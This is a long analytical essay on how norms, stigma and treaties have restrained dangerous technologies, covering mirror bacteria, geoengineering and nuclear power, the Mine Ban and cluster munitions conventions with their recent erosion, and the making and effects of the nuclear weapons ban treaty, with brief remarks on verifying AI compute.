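The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such an organism and that, with few natural enemies, it could spread through people, animals and plants. They thought making one was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

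Some of the signatories had been working toward mirror cells, and Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project. The scientists also proposed a fairly clear rule that nobody should build a living mirror cell, but that research on individual mirror-image molecules could go on. These molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

This is the purest example here of a norm against development, since creating the organism would itself be the dangerous act. The norm is easier to maintain because few laboratories could attempt the work and their members know one another. But no treaty backs it, and no researcher with money and a strong reason to go ahead has yet tested it. It scores high for specificity because it draws a clear line, but it is too new to be durable, and few governments have taken a position.

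### Technologies that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, looked for technologies that progressed slowly or not at all even though some people had strong reasons to pursue them. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the case studies, which cover geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

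The stakes were large. Korzekwa estimates that cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but the first covid challenge trial took place after regulators had approved several vaccines. American safety rules raised the cost of building a nuclear plant about tenfold, and Italy banned nuclear power.

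He gives much of the credit to social norms, especially norms against defying a regulator. A drug company that had infected volunteers without permission would have risked a fine, and doctors might also have refused to deal with it. He also thinks it matters that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong and rarely thank them for approving something that goes well.

Law played the smallest role in the taboo on geoengineering. Climate scientists avoided the subject for years until Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, published a paper on it in 2006. Two years later, the number of papers a year had risen more than twentyfold. So a small profession can keep a taboo going without any law, and one prestigious member can break it. Running outdoor experiments remained much harder than writing papers. Harvard researchers gave up a planned balloon experiment in 2024, three years after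 opposition in Sweden stopped a test flight that would have released no particles.

The study also found that restraint on use can slow development. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when costs began to rise. With fewer plants being built, engineers learned less about building them well. People who can only stigmatize the use of a technology may therefore still slow its development. But nuclear warheads became far more advanced during decades in which nobody used one, because testing taught designers what they needed to know. Korzekwa doubts that limits on deployment would slow dangerous AI as much as they slowed nuclear power, because AI might advance with little deployment.

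The study covers only three cases, all chosen because people held back, so it is not evidence of how often people hold back. Korzekwa says his writing is more confident than his beliefs. He is most unsure about who was really tempted, because a cooler planet or a faster vaccine would benefit millions of people, but a company could not necessarily charge them for it. The incentive might therefore have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

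### Stigma, lack of demand, or law

The scores in the table use Legro's criteria and are rough judgments.

| Case | Target | Breach | Verification | Specificity / durability / concordance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1925 | Use | Gas attack | Victims and enemy notice | High / high / high | Mostly held between armies that could retaliate |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Possession and use | Hidden stocks or an attack | Inspectors | High / medium / high | Declared stocks gone, some cheating |
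| Biological weapons, 1972 | Development and possession | Work with a hostile purpose | No inspectorate | Low / medium / high | Large secret Soviet program |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Use and transfer | Weapon designed to blind | Injuries show use | High / medium / medium | No known battlefield use of a banned weapon |
| Human cloning | Birth | Cloned child | National law, genetic tests | High / medium / medium | No confirmed case |
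| Embryo editing | Pregnancy | Edited child | National law, scientists' reports | High / low / medium | He punished, research continues |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Creation | Living mirror cell | Funders and colleagues | High / low / low | Nobody able to make one yet |

The table does not show that the best-scoring norms caused the restraint. The norms against lasers and cloning held where few people wanted what they prohibited. The great powers accepted inspectors in their chemical plants once gas had lost most of its military value. Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on whether states want arms control, although they think it is too simple to say that only useless weapons can be banned. The Soviet germ program is the clearest case in which a government wanted the weapon, nobody could check compliance, and the treaty did not stop it.

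Law seems to work best on people whom a court can reach. A Chinese court could imprison He Jiankui, but no court had that power over the Soviet leadership. Yet before the scandal, China had only weak rules on edited embryos, so prosecutors had to charge him with practicing medicine without a license. The specific law came after the outrage, so in this case stigma helped to produce law.

Stigma by itself has done most in small professions, where the people who could build a technology depend on the good opinion of those who object to it. Climate scientists were in that position before 2006, and biologists who might make mirror cells are in it now. Outside money weakens this dependence. Preventive does not need a university's approval to raise funds, and in October 2025 the geoengineering company Stardust announced that it had raised $60 million from investors. Both companies raised money when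 somebody expected to profit, which is consistent with Korzekwa's doubt about the earlier restraint.

Building advanced AI is in some ways easier to monitor than germ warfare. Daley notes that a cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial installation that draws a great deal of power. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs, and the information an inspector needs could also reveal how a laboratory works. Korzekwa similarly notes that it soon becomes obvious when someone is building a nuclear reactor, but that a data center training a new AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. Outsiders can therefore see the data centers that might be used to build superintelligence, but mostly cannot tell whether they are being used in ways a ban would forbid.

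## Do weapons bans affect states that never join?

In 2007 several peace organizations, disappointed by the 2005 NPT review conference, founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). According to Sauer and Reveraert, they were following the example of the campaign that won a treaty against landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty, but its supporters say it restrains some states that haven't joined. ICAN hoped for the same effect on the nuclear-armed states.

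### Leaving the consensus forum

An antipersonnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes close, and it can kill a farmer or a child decades after soldiers laid it. Six organizations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They had seen what mines did to the communities where they worked and decided that only a complete ban would help, according to the campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

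Governments first took up the problem of antipersonnel mines at a conference to review a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. The conference worked by consensus, so any state could block a proposal. In May 1996 it agreed on tighter rules, including a requirement that antipersonnel mines scattered from a distance destroy themselves after a time, but it did not come close to a ban.

Canada then invited governments that favored a ban to a meeting in Ottawa that October. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated. At the final talks, in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a delay before the main duties applied, and permission to keep the antipersonnel mines packed with its antitank mines. In a forum that required consensus,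 it could have held out for these terms, but in Oslo the other governments turned them down, and the United States refused to sign. That December 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, and they must destroy their stocks within four years.

Ten years later Norway used the same method against cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter small bomblets. Many bomblets fail to explode and then act like mines, as they did in southern Lebanon after Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006. When the consensus forum would not negotiate a ban that November, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and 107 of them adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. The United States did not attend but lobbied its allies. Under the final text, members may fight alongside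 non-members that use cluster munitions, but must discourage them from using them.

### How a treaty can press on outsiders

The political scientist Adam Bower's *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) gives the fullest argument that a treaty can change what states regard as acceptable even if the strongest states reject it. The treaty has the standing of law, and it builds on older rules that outsiders already accept, such as the duty to spare civilians. As more states join, an outsider that lays mines faces more pressure to justify doing so. It may start to argue on the treaty's terms, claiming that its mines are safer or its circumstances special, which makes it harder to treat mines as ordinary weapons. This works only on governments that care about having to justify themselves, which is also Goffman's condition for stigma.

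A weapons ban can also create practical problems for states outside it, which could affect even a government that felt no shame. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not help anyone else lay mines, so allies that have joined cannot transport an outsider's mines or plan minefields with it. Norway, Italy and Spain had the United States remove the antipersonnel mines it stored on their territory. But Germany, Japan and Britain, the allies with the largest American bases, let the mines stay, arguing that they did not control them.

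Bans also take customers away from arms makers in states that never join. Each government that joins stops buying the weapon, and the companies may decide that the remaining orders are not worth the bad publicity. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. This pressure has little effect on governments that own their arms factories, such as Russia's and China's.

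### What outsiders have done

More than 50 states once produced antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Four of the 40 never joined the Mine Ban Treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Open trade in the mines had almost ended by the late 1990s, and several states outside the treaty, including India, Pakistan and South Korea, announced that they would not export them. At least 70 armed groups, which cannot join a treaty between states, have promised since 1997 to stop using mines.

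The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty. In 1997, 142 states voted for it, and in 2024, 173 did. No state voted against it until 2023, and in 2024 only Russia did. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea have explained that they support the treaty's humanitarian aims but have special security needs. Finnemore and Sikkink would count such justifications as a sign that the norm had spread. But a government can justify abstaining in this way and go on laying mines.

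The Mine Ban Treaty had little visible effect on non-members that badly wanted mines. India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border during the crisis of 2001 and 2002. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the International Campaign to Ban Landmines began publishing its annual reports in 1999. Since 2022, Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine, some made as recently as 2021. These governments were fighting or expecting to fight on or near their own borders, and none relied on treaty members for its defense.

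The number of states outside the Mine Ban Treaty that produce antipersonnel mines or reserve the right to rose from 12 in *Landmine Monitor* (2025) to 15 in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). *Landmines* also reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Casualty figures are a poor measure of current use, however, because part of the increase came from Syria, where refugees were returning to land mined years earlier.

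### The American reversals

The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before there was a treaty banning them. In 2014 President Obama banned their use outside the Korean peninsula and ordered the destruction of mines not needed there, according to Good Morning America. President Trump cancelled Obama's policy in January 2020, and the White House said its limits could put American forces "at a severe disadvantage". Commanders could now use mines anywhere as long as they were "non-persistent", meaning they destroyed or deactivated themselves, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*.

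In June 2022 President Biden returned to something close to Obama's rules, again with an exception for Korea. He also promised not to produce or acquire antipersonnel mines or, with few exceptions, to export them. But in November 2024, with Russian infantry advancing in eastern Ukraine, he agreed to send mines to the Ukrainians. Mutalov (2024) reports in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said they needed things that could slow the Russians down. The Stimson Center notes that a second shipment followed twelve days after the first. Ukraine belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, so a state outside the treaty was helping a member break it, the reverse of the influence that Bower describes.

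Trump removed the limits again in his second term. In a 2 December memorandum (Department of War, 2025), Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the president had rescinded Biden's policy. Hegseth ordered a new policy with no geographic limits, calling mines a "force multiplier" that would help American troops fight larger armies. He did not mention the Mine Ban Treaty. Biden's officials had presented the transfers to Ukraine as a limited exception to a rule they still accepted. Hegseth defended the weapon itself, which is a sign that a norm is weakening.

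Nearly four months later, there were signs that the United States had used mines in the war with Iran. Photographs taken near Shiraz appeared to show American Gator antitank mines, which aircraft scatter from dispensers, according to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons': Evidence Reveals US May Be Dropping Landmines on Iran*. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover antitank mines. Gator dispensers can also hold antipersonnel mines, but none were visible in the photographs.

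Apart from that possible case, American practice has changed less than the country's policy. The same report dates the last American use of antipersonnel mines to Afghanistan in 2002. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States moved about 90,000 of them to the region and apparently used none. It also used none in the last year of Trump's first term, when the rules allowed it.

The stigma may explain this restraint, but commanders also had their own reasons. In 2002 Congress's auditors reported that some officers in the 1991 Gulf War had been reluctant to lay mines because they might kill American troops or slow their advance. An army that expects to attack quickly, with control of the air, loses little by leaving mines in storage. The American case therefore fits Bower's theory but is a weak test of it. The Biden administration eventually decided that mines were useful when Ukraine had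 to hold a long front against infantry.

### Cluster munitions in Ukraine

American restraint on cluster munitions followed a similar course. Human Rights Watch's *US: Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) says the United States has "long benefited from the powerful stigma" against them and has not used them in its own operations since 2009. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would use only types that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017, when it had too few replacements.

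Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and both have used these weapons in their war. Russia has fired them at Ukrainian towns since the first days of its invasion. In April 2022 one hit a crowded railway station in Kramatorsk and killed more than fifty people. Russia denied responsibility, and in July 2023 Putin claimed that his forces had not used cluster munitions at all. The denials suggest that he saw some harm in admitting it, though not enough to make him stop.

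That same month Biden approved the first of several shipments of cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running out of ordinary artillery ammunition. He called it a very difficult decision. Britain, Canada and Spain, all members of the convention, sincerely objected to using the weapons but did nothing to stop the shipments. Some shells reportedly passed through an American base in Germany, another member. Germany's president said his country should not block the United States.

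Since then the United States has begun to rebuild its supply. Human Rights Watch cites media reports of a Pentagon contract, worth at least $210 million, for new cluster shells from an Israeli state-owned manufacturer. Textron's withdrawal had made cluster munitions harder to buy at home, but Israel, which has also not joined the ban, was willing to sell them.

### The withdrawals of 2025

On 18 March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said military threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced two weeks later that it would follow. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for one. All five gave formal notice that summer, and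 by 20 February 2026 their withdrawals had taken effect, making them the first countries to leave the treaty.

The armed forces of Latvia, Estonia and Finland had not asked to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal. Their commander said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines", that mines did little against armored units, and that somebody would have to watch the minefields day and night. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country did not currently need to leave. Finland's military had said in 2022 that it did not regard the mines as a critical capability.

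The ministers may have judged the danger differently as the war went on. They may also have wanted to show Moscow and their own voters that they would rule nothing out. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention that March, although it had never used or produced the weapons. Under either explanation, the low military value of mines did not keep states in the treaty once their leaders felt that staying made them look unprepared.

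UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was "gravely concerned" about the withdrawals. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the consensus against mines was starting to fracture, and 101 Nobel laureates signed a statement of concern. At least 22 members and the African Group at the UN also objected, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines considers the overall reaction of governments "relatively muted".

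Ukraine could not withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty, because members may not leave during a war. In July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which is also not allowed. The other members rejected the suspension at a Geneva meeting that Ukraine did not attend, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. By then Ukrainian units were dropping homemade mines from drones. "Moral considerations have no place when defending oneself," the deputy director of a Ukrainian demining center told a reporter.

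### When stigma reaches outsiders

A weapon's military value matters most, as Scharre and Lamberth found for arms control generally, but that value changes with circumstances. Mines were of little use to the United States after the Cold War, when it fought weak enemies far from home. They became useful again in Ukraine, where an army short of soldiers had to hold a front hundreds of miles long. Mine use has followed fear of invasion more closely than treaty membership. Ukraine lays mines even though it is a member, and the United States has mostly not used them even though it never joined.

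An army can accept a stigma more easily when it has a substitute for the weapon. Rich armies can often use aircraft, artillery or mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Hegseth told the services to look for devices that troops can switch on and off, so even his policy may eventually reduce the need for ordinary mines. Poorer armies have fewer alternatives, and armed groups often make their own mines because they have nothing else.

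Both campaigns drew their moral force from visible victims, but this also gave states that never joined a counterargument. People lose their legs to mines that stay active for decades, so the United States argues that mines that destroy themselves within 30 days are different. The treaty rejects this distinction, and self-destruct devices sometimes fail. Still, the American promise not to use long-lasting mines has survived every policy change since 2020, including Hegseth's. The stigma seems to have attached most firmly to the mines that did the most visible harm.

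Dependence on allies probably explains some of the difference between the United States and Russia, but the allies have to be willing to use their influence. Seven of the governments that objected to the 2025 withdrawals belong to NATO, including Britain, Germany and Canada, and none is known to have penalized a state for leaving. The market for mines may also be returning. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and that Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies.

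## How was the nuclear ban treaty made without the nuclear-armed states?

The organizers of the nuclear ban treaty had learned from the landmine campaign that governments could conclude a weapons treaty without the great powers. Their task was harder in one respect, because no government that voted for the nuclear ban had nuclear weapons to give up, whereas many that signed the landmine treaty had mines to destroy.

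The members of the NPT meet every five years to review it, and they make decisions by consensus. The 2005 conference could not agree on any substantive statement, and its failure led to the founding of ICAN. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, Britain's CND and other founders launched the campaign in Melbourne in April 2007. By February 2017 it included about 450 organizations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *UN Nuclear Weapons Ban with Beatrice Fihn and Susi Snyder* (2017). Tim Wright, ICAN's treaty coordinator, recalled "a strong sense of injustice" at how nuclear-armed states had treated the rest, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft (2023). Even the Carnegie Endowment (2017), which thought a ban might set disarmament back, called the effort inevitable and traced the trouble to the NPT's unequal bargain.

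### The humanitarian initiative

In April 2010 Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told diplomats in Geneva that they should treat nuclear weapons as a humanitarian issue instead of one of "military doctrines and power politics". A month later the NPT review conference expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". In the history *On Theories of Change*, Williams (2026), a critic of the ban who attended the conferences that followed, writes that Swiss diplomats and the Red Cross had lobbied for this language and that France accepted it only after much objection.

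Because the review conference worked by consensus, the five recognized nuclear powers had agreed to the phrase. Sauer and Reveraert report that advocates of stigma take this agreement as evidence that those governments already share some of their critics' beliefs, which is Goffman's condition. The evidence is weak, because a government can accept that a weapon would do terrible harm and think that this harm is why it deters.

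Norway invited governments to Oslo in March 2013 to discuss what a nuclear explosion would do, and more than 120 came. They heard that the effects of an explosion were well known and would cross borders, and that no international body could cope with the humanitarian disaster. India and Pakistan attended, but the five recognized nuclear powers stayed away, saying in a joint statement that the meeting would divert attention from practical steps. Official emails released at the time suggest that Britain had planned to go until the other four persuaded it not to.

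In February 2014, 148 states met in Nayarit, Mexico. The Mexican chairman closed the conference by calling for a legally binding ban on nuclear weapons, which surprised even Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat in charge of the next conference. Several American allies objected. Germany said the comparison between nuclear weapons and landmines was unconvincing, because mines had "never played a central role in the international system".

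The third conference, in Vienna that December, drew 158 states, including the United States and Britain. Sue Coleman-Haseldine, an Aboriginal Australian, described the "black mist" that British tests had spread over her people's land. At the end, Austria pledged to help fill what it saw as a "legal gap", since treaties banned biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. The text became the Humanitarian Pledge, whose signatories promised to work to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons. *Contests of legitimacy and value* (Considine, 2019) counts 127 governments that endorsed it.

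Support had grown quickly. Sixteen countries joined a humanitarian statement in May 2012, 34 joined a similar one that October, and 155 joined one in 2014. This growth looks like a norm cascade, though a government without nuclear weapons gives up very little by signing a statement.

### A forum without vetoes

The 2015 NPT review conference failed, officially because of a dispute over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had made no progress for years, partly because Pakistan blocked talks on ending the production of bomb material. Both forums worked by consensus, so a single nuclear-armed state could stop a ban in either, but it had only one vote in the UN General Assembly.

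The Assembly set up a working group that was open to all its members and met in 2016. No nuclear-armed state took part. Some participants wanted a full convention, with a timetable for disarmament and a way to verify it. Twenty-one states, including American allies, proposed a series of smaller measures within the existing forums. The group recommended negotiating a prohibition. In an October committee vote, most nuclear-armed states opposed the plan, but China, India and Pakistan abstained and North Korea voted in favor. The full Assembly approved it that December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

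When the talks opened in New York in March 2017, Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, protested outside the room that "we have to be realistic". Inside, campaigners supplied delegates with arguments and worked through the list of speakers. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The Netherlands was the only NATO member that took part. Its delegates said the treaty conflicted with their NATO obligations, contained provisions nobody could verify and might undermine the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*.

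The treaty could be made without the nuclear-armed states because ICAN had changed its goal. It had once worked for a comprehensive convention with inventories, inspectors and a schedule for dismantling warheads, which only the states that owned the warheads could agree to. A short prohibition needed none of this. In Just Security's *How We Persuaded 122 Countries to Ban Nuclear Weapons*, Fihn and two colleagues explain that they were less interested in surveillance and sanctions than in a treaty that "casts as pariahs" the defenders of nuclear weapons. Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, call the result "a daring act of self-empowerment".

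The two sides disagree about who shut out whom. Supporters say the nuclear powers boycotted the process. Williams interviewed American officials who denied this, and she argues that the organizers deliberately kept the nuclear powers at a distance. Washington offered to send an expert on responding to nuclear incidents to Nayarit, but Mexico issued the agenda without settling the matter. Before Vienna, Austrian officials assured the Americans that the meeting would be a discussion of facts, but it ended with the pledge. An American official recalled a leader of the ban movement saying, "I'm not interested in the U.S. doing more."

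She gives convincing evidence that some organizers had stopped looking for a compromise. Her claim that the powers did not coordinate is less convincing, since she also reports their joint statement on Oslo and the emails about Britain. The talks were open to every UN member.

### Stigmatizing first and disarming later

Fihn never claimed that the treaty would abolish anything directly. "Banning nuclear weapons is not the same as eliminating them," she wrote in *Support a Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons*. Her argument, as she and her colleagues made it in several articles, runs roughly as follows:

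1. Any use of nuclear weapons would do unacceptable harm to civilians, and deterrence will one day fail.
2. Governments will not disarm while they value nuclear weapons as necessary for their security.
3. That value depends on what people believe about the weapons, and beliefs can change.
4. A treaty that outlaws the weapons for everybody turns disapproval into a legal standard, as earlier treaties did for landmines and poison gas.
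5. Governments want a good reputation, so they will find it harder to justify possessing an outlawed weapon.
6. A ban that the nuclear-armed states reject can therefore still bring disarmament closer.

Few people dispute the harm to civilians. Fihn is more confident that deterrence will fail than she has grounds to be. If the chance of failure were a steady 1 percent a year, there would be about an even chance of a failure within 70 years, but nobody knows the real figure or whether it is steady. Her opponents would also want to compare the risk of deterrence failing with the risk of large conventional wars in a world without nuclear weapons.

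Fihn's argument depends heavily on whether the value of nuclear weapons lies in people's beliefs. In *Prohibition and Its Discontents*, a reply to Fihn, Williams (2017) objects that governments have real security concerns, which campaigners cannot dismiss as perceptions. Each side seems partly right. Stigma could reduce the prestige of having a bomb, but a warhead can destroy a city whatever people think of it. Fihn's argument should therefore work better on a government that keeps nuclear weapons largely for status than on one that expects an invasion.

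Considine questions whether a legal ban will stigmatize the possession of nuclear weapons. Landmine campaigners stigmatized a weapon that armies had regarded as unremarkable. Nuclear weapons already carried a stigma, but the NPT still treats five governments as legitimate owners. She argues that campaigners cannot delegitimize possession without challenging the NPT more directly than the ban treaty's supporters have been willing to do. This is the more serious difficulty, because those supporters also need the NPT to stop new states from getting the bomb.

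Fihn's conclusion also depends on the pressure reaching every nuclear-armed state. ICAN can campaign freely in Britain, France and the United States but not in China, Russia or North Korea. Williams warns that success could disarm democracies while dictatorships keep their weapons. Kmentt replies that democracies are always the first to debate such questions, as they are with human rights. That answers the complaint that the treaty singles out democracies, but not Williams's worry that only democracies would disarm.

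### What the treaty forbids

The treaty bans developing nuclear weapons, using them and steps in between, and unlike the taboo it also covers retaliation. It bans threats to use them too, which rules out deterrence because deterrence is a standing threat. Members may not transfer nuclear weapons or let other countries station them on their territory, and Shetty and Raynova's *Breakthrough or Breakpoint?* lists this among the main prohibitions. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey are widely known to host American bombs, which they would have to send back if they joined. Members may still be allied with a nuclear-armed state, but they may not help or encourage it to do anything the treaty bans.

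A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty in two ways. It can destroy its weapons first and then let an international authority verify that they are gone, or it can join while it still has them, take them off operational status at once, and destroy them under a binding plan with a deadline. The drafters left the deadline and the choice of authority to be decided later. At their first meeting, in 2022, the members debated timelines, as the Arms Control Association's *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty* reports, and settled on ten years for destroying an arsenal and 90 days for removing another country's weapons. Considine fairly describes the disarmament provisions as "preliminary and minimal", because the drafters could not work out the details of dismantling arsenals whose owners were absent.

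The treaty also requires members to clean up contaminated land and help victims of nuclear use and testing under their jurisdiction, and other members must assist these members. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of tests, therefore has these duties, but Russia does not because it has not joined.

The treaty also lets a member withdraw with a year's notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The NPT has a similar clause. Some delegations understandably opposed the ban treaty's clause because it implies that a country in enough danger might be entitled to nuclear weapons, which is what the nuclear-armed states say about themselves.

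### The case against the treaty

On the day of the vote, three days after North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join. In a joint statement quoted in JURIST's *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty* (2017), they said that the treaty "clearly disregards the realities of the international security environment" and is incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years.

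The supporters agreed that the treaty was incompatible with deterrence, since that was its purpose. In Just Security, Fihn and her colleagues answer that nuclear weapons have a poor record of preventing war and have harmed many people who lived near test sites. Their point about war is a weak reply to the three governments, whose statement was only about Europe and North Asia after 1945. But the governments could not prove that nuclear weapons had kept the peace there. The supporters' better reply is that fallout would reach countries that never agreed to rely on deterrence.

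NATO governments said in September 2017 that a treaty that did not engage any state with nuclear weapons would not reduce arsenals or make any country safer. Kmentt replies that law comes first, because prohibiting biological and chemical weapons created the legal basis for eliminating them and a nuclear ban can do the same. Those precedents give his argument little support, since the United States had lost interest in both kinds of weapon before it agreed to ban possessing them.

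Critics say the ban could damage the NPT by leading governments to neglect the older treaty, or by making the ban's weaker inspection rules the standard. The ban requires members to keep their existing inspection arrangements, but not to accept the stricter ones that many states have adopted since the 1990s. The United States later wrote to governments that had ratified the ban, asking them to reverse their decision because the treaty "turns back the clock on verification and disarmament".

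Supporters say the ban carries out the NPT's own promise of disarmament, and the ban's preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of that effort. The members' existing NPT obligations are also reassuring, because they would still apply to a state that left the ban. The argument about inspections is harder to answer. Williams reports that two analysts, Adam Mount and Richard Nephew, proposed expelling from the ban any state that broke the NPT's rules, and that the ban's supporters largely ignored such suggestions.

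Sagan and Valentino, who ran the Iran survey experiment, made a different criticism in an essay subtitled "Opportunities Lost". They did not object to the humanitarian conferences, but thought that turning them toward a "divisive and ultimately ineffective ban" had wasted a chance to work with the states that could reduce nuclear dangers.

Supporters reply that the nuclear-armed states had been promising progress since 1968. Williams thinks the initiative was impatient, because Kmentt dates its start to 2011, only a year after the NPT members had agreed on a new plan of action. But her own interviews suggest that the supporters lost little by not waiting. Senior American officials never held a meeting on the conferences, and one explanation her interviewees gave for staying away was that "nobody cared enough". The United States ignored the Oslo conference but sent a delegation to Vienna less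 than two years later, so more patience might have achieved something with the Americans. Russia did not attend any of the three conferences.

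## Has the ban treaty stigmatized nuclear weapons?

Fihn and her colleagues wanted the ban treaty to turn the defenders of nuclear weapons into pariahs, but a government can react to stigma without giving up its weapons. Sauer and Reveraert list five reactions: avoidance, rejection, counter-stigmatization, evasion and recognition. A government's reaction is evidence of whether it shares its critics' beliefs, which is Goffman's condition for feeling disgraced.

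### Five ways to live with a stigma

Avoidance means hiding the discrediting attribute or staying away from occasions where others would bring it up. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and European governments that host American bombs won't confirm that they do. Japanese governments long kept silent about secret agreements that let American warships bring nuclear warheads into port. Sauer and Reveraert also count the nuclear-armed states' absence from most of the humanitarian conferences and from the 2017 treaty talks.

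In rejection, a state admits that the stigma exists but denies that it applies. When a far-right party entered Austria's government in 2000, other European countries imposed symbolic sanctions. Austrians replied that they had chosen their government in a free election, as European principles require, and the sanctions ended with the party still in office. The United States made a similar argument about disarmament at the NPT review conference in May 2026. An opinion article in InDepthNews quotes its closing statement as "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." If the treaty required only non-proliferation, the nuclear powers it recognizes would have no reason to be ashamed of keeping their weapons.

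Counter-stigmatization means presenting what others condemn as a source of pride or a higher duty. Cuba did this with communism, for which the United States shunned it. Nuclear-armed states say their weapons protect the nation and keep the peace, and in 2022 North Korea wrote its nuclear status into law and called it irreversible.

A state that evades the stigma accepts that having nuclear weapons is regrettable but blames another country for it. India points to China and Pakistan, and Pakistan points to India. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who became Pakistan's leader in 1971, said his people would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb.

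The ban's supporters want recognition, in which a state accepts the judgment and changes. Sauer and Reveraert's nuclear example is South Africa. According to Archbishop Desmond Tutu, President de Klerk called giving up the bomb an essential part of the country's passage from pariah to accepted member of the family of nations. But South Africa was a pariah because of apartheid, and it admitted to having the bomb only after dismantling it. The case shows that a government may disarm to improve its general reputation, but it is weaker evidence that shame about nuclear weapons can lead to disarmament.

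Governments that avoid or evade act as though they accept part of the criticism, since they wouldn't need to hide or excuse something they thought admirable. Rejection and counter-stigmatization suggest that a government doesn't accept it. But most of these examples are older than the ban treaty and have other explanations. Israel adopted its policy of silence in the 1960s, partly to avoid a confrontation with Washington, and NATO's secrecy about where it keeps bombs also makes them harder to attack. To find an effect of the treaty, we have to look at what has changed since 2017.

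### Membership after the tipping point

The treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first Review Conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Signatories have declared that they intend to join but are not yet bound by the prohibitions. The parties make up 38 percent of the about 197 eligible states, which include a few outside the UN, such as the Holy See.

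That is more than the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip, but the growth has not looked like a cascade. The treaty gained its first 50 parties in a little over three years, and by June 2022 it had 65, almost exactly a third of the eligible states. It has gained ten in the four and a half years since. The Mine Ban Treaty, by comparison, had about 130 parties within four years of taking effect.

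One reason for the slowdown may be that the countries with the least to give up joined early. Most parties are in Latin America, Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific, where regional treaties had already banned nuclear weapons. At least 21 of the 122 governments that voted for the treaty in 2017 have neither signed nor joined. Sweden voted for it, commissioned an inquiry that advised against signing, announced in 2019 that it would not sign for the time being, and entered NATO in 2024. Switzerland also voted for it, but a Swiss government report in 2018 advised against joining, partly because the country might want the protection of a nuclear-armed ally in an extreme emergency. Neither government disputed that nuclear weapons were inhumane, but both objected to the ban because of its effect on their own defense.

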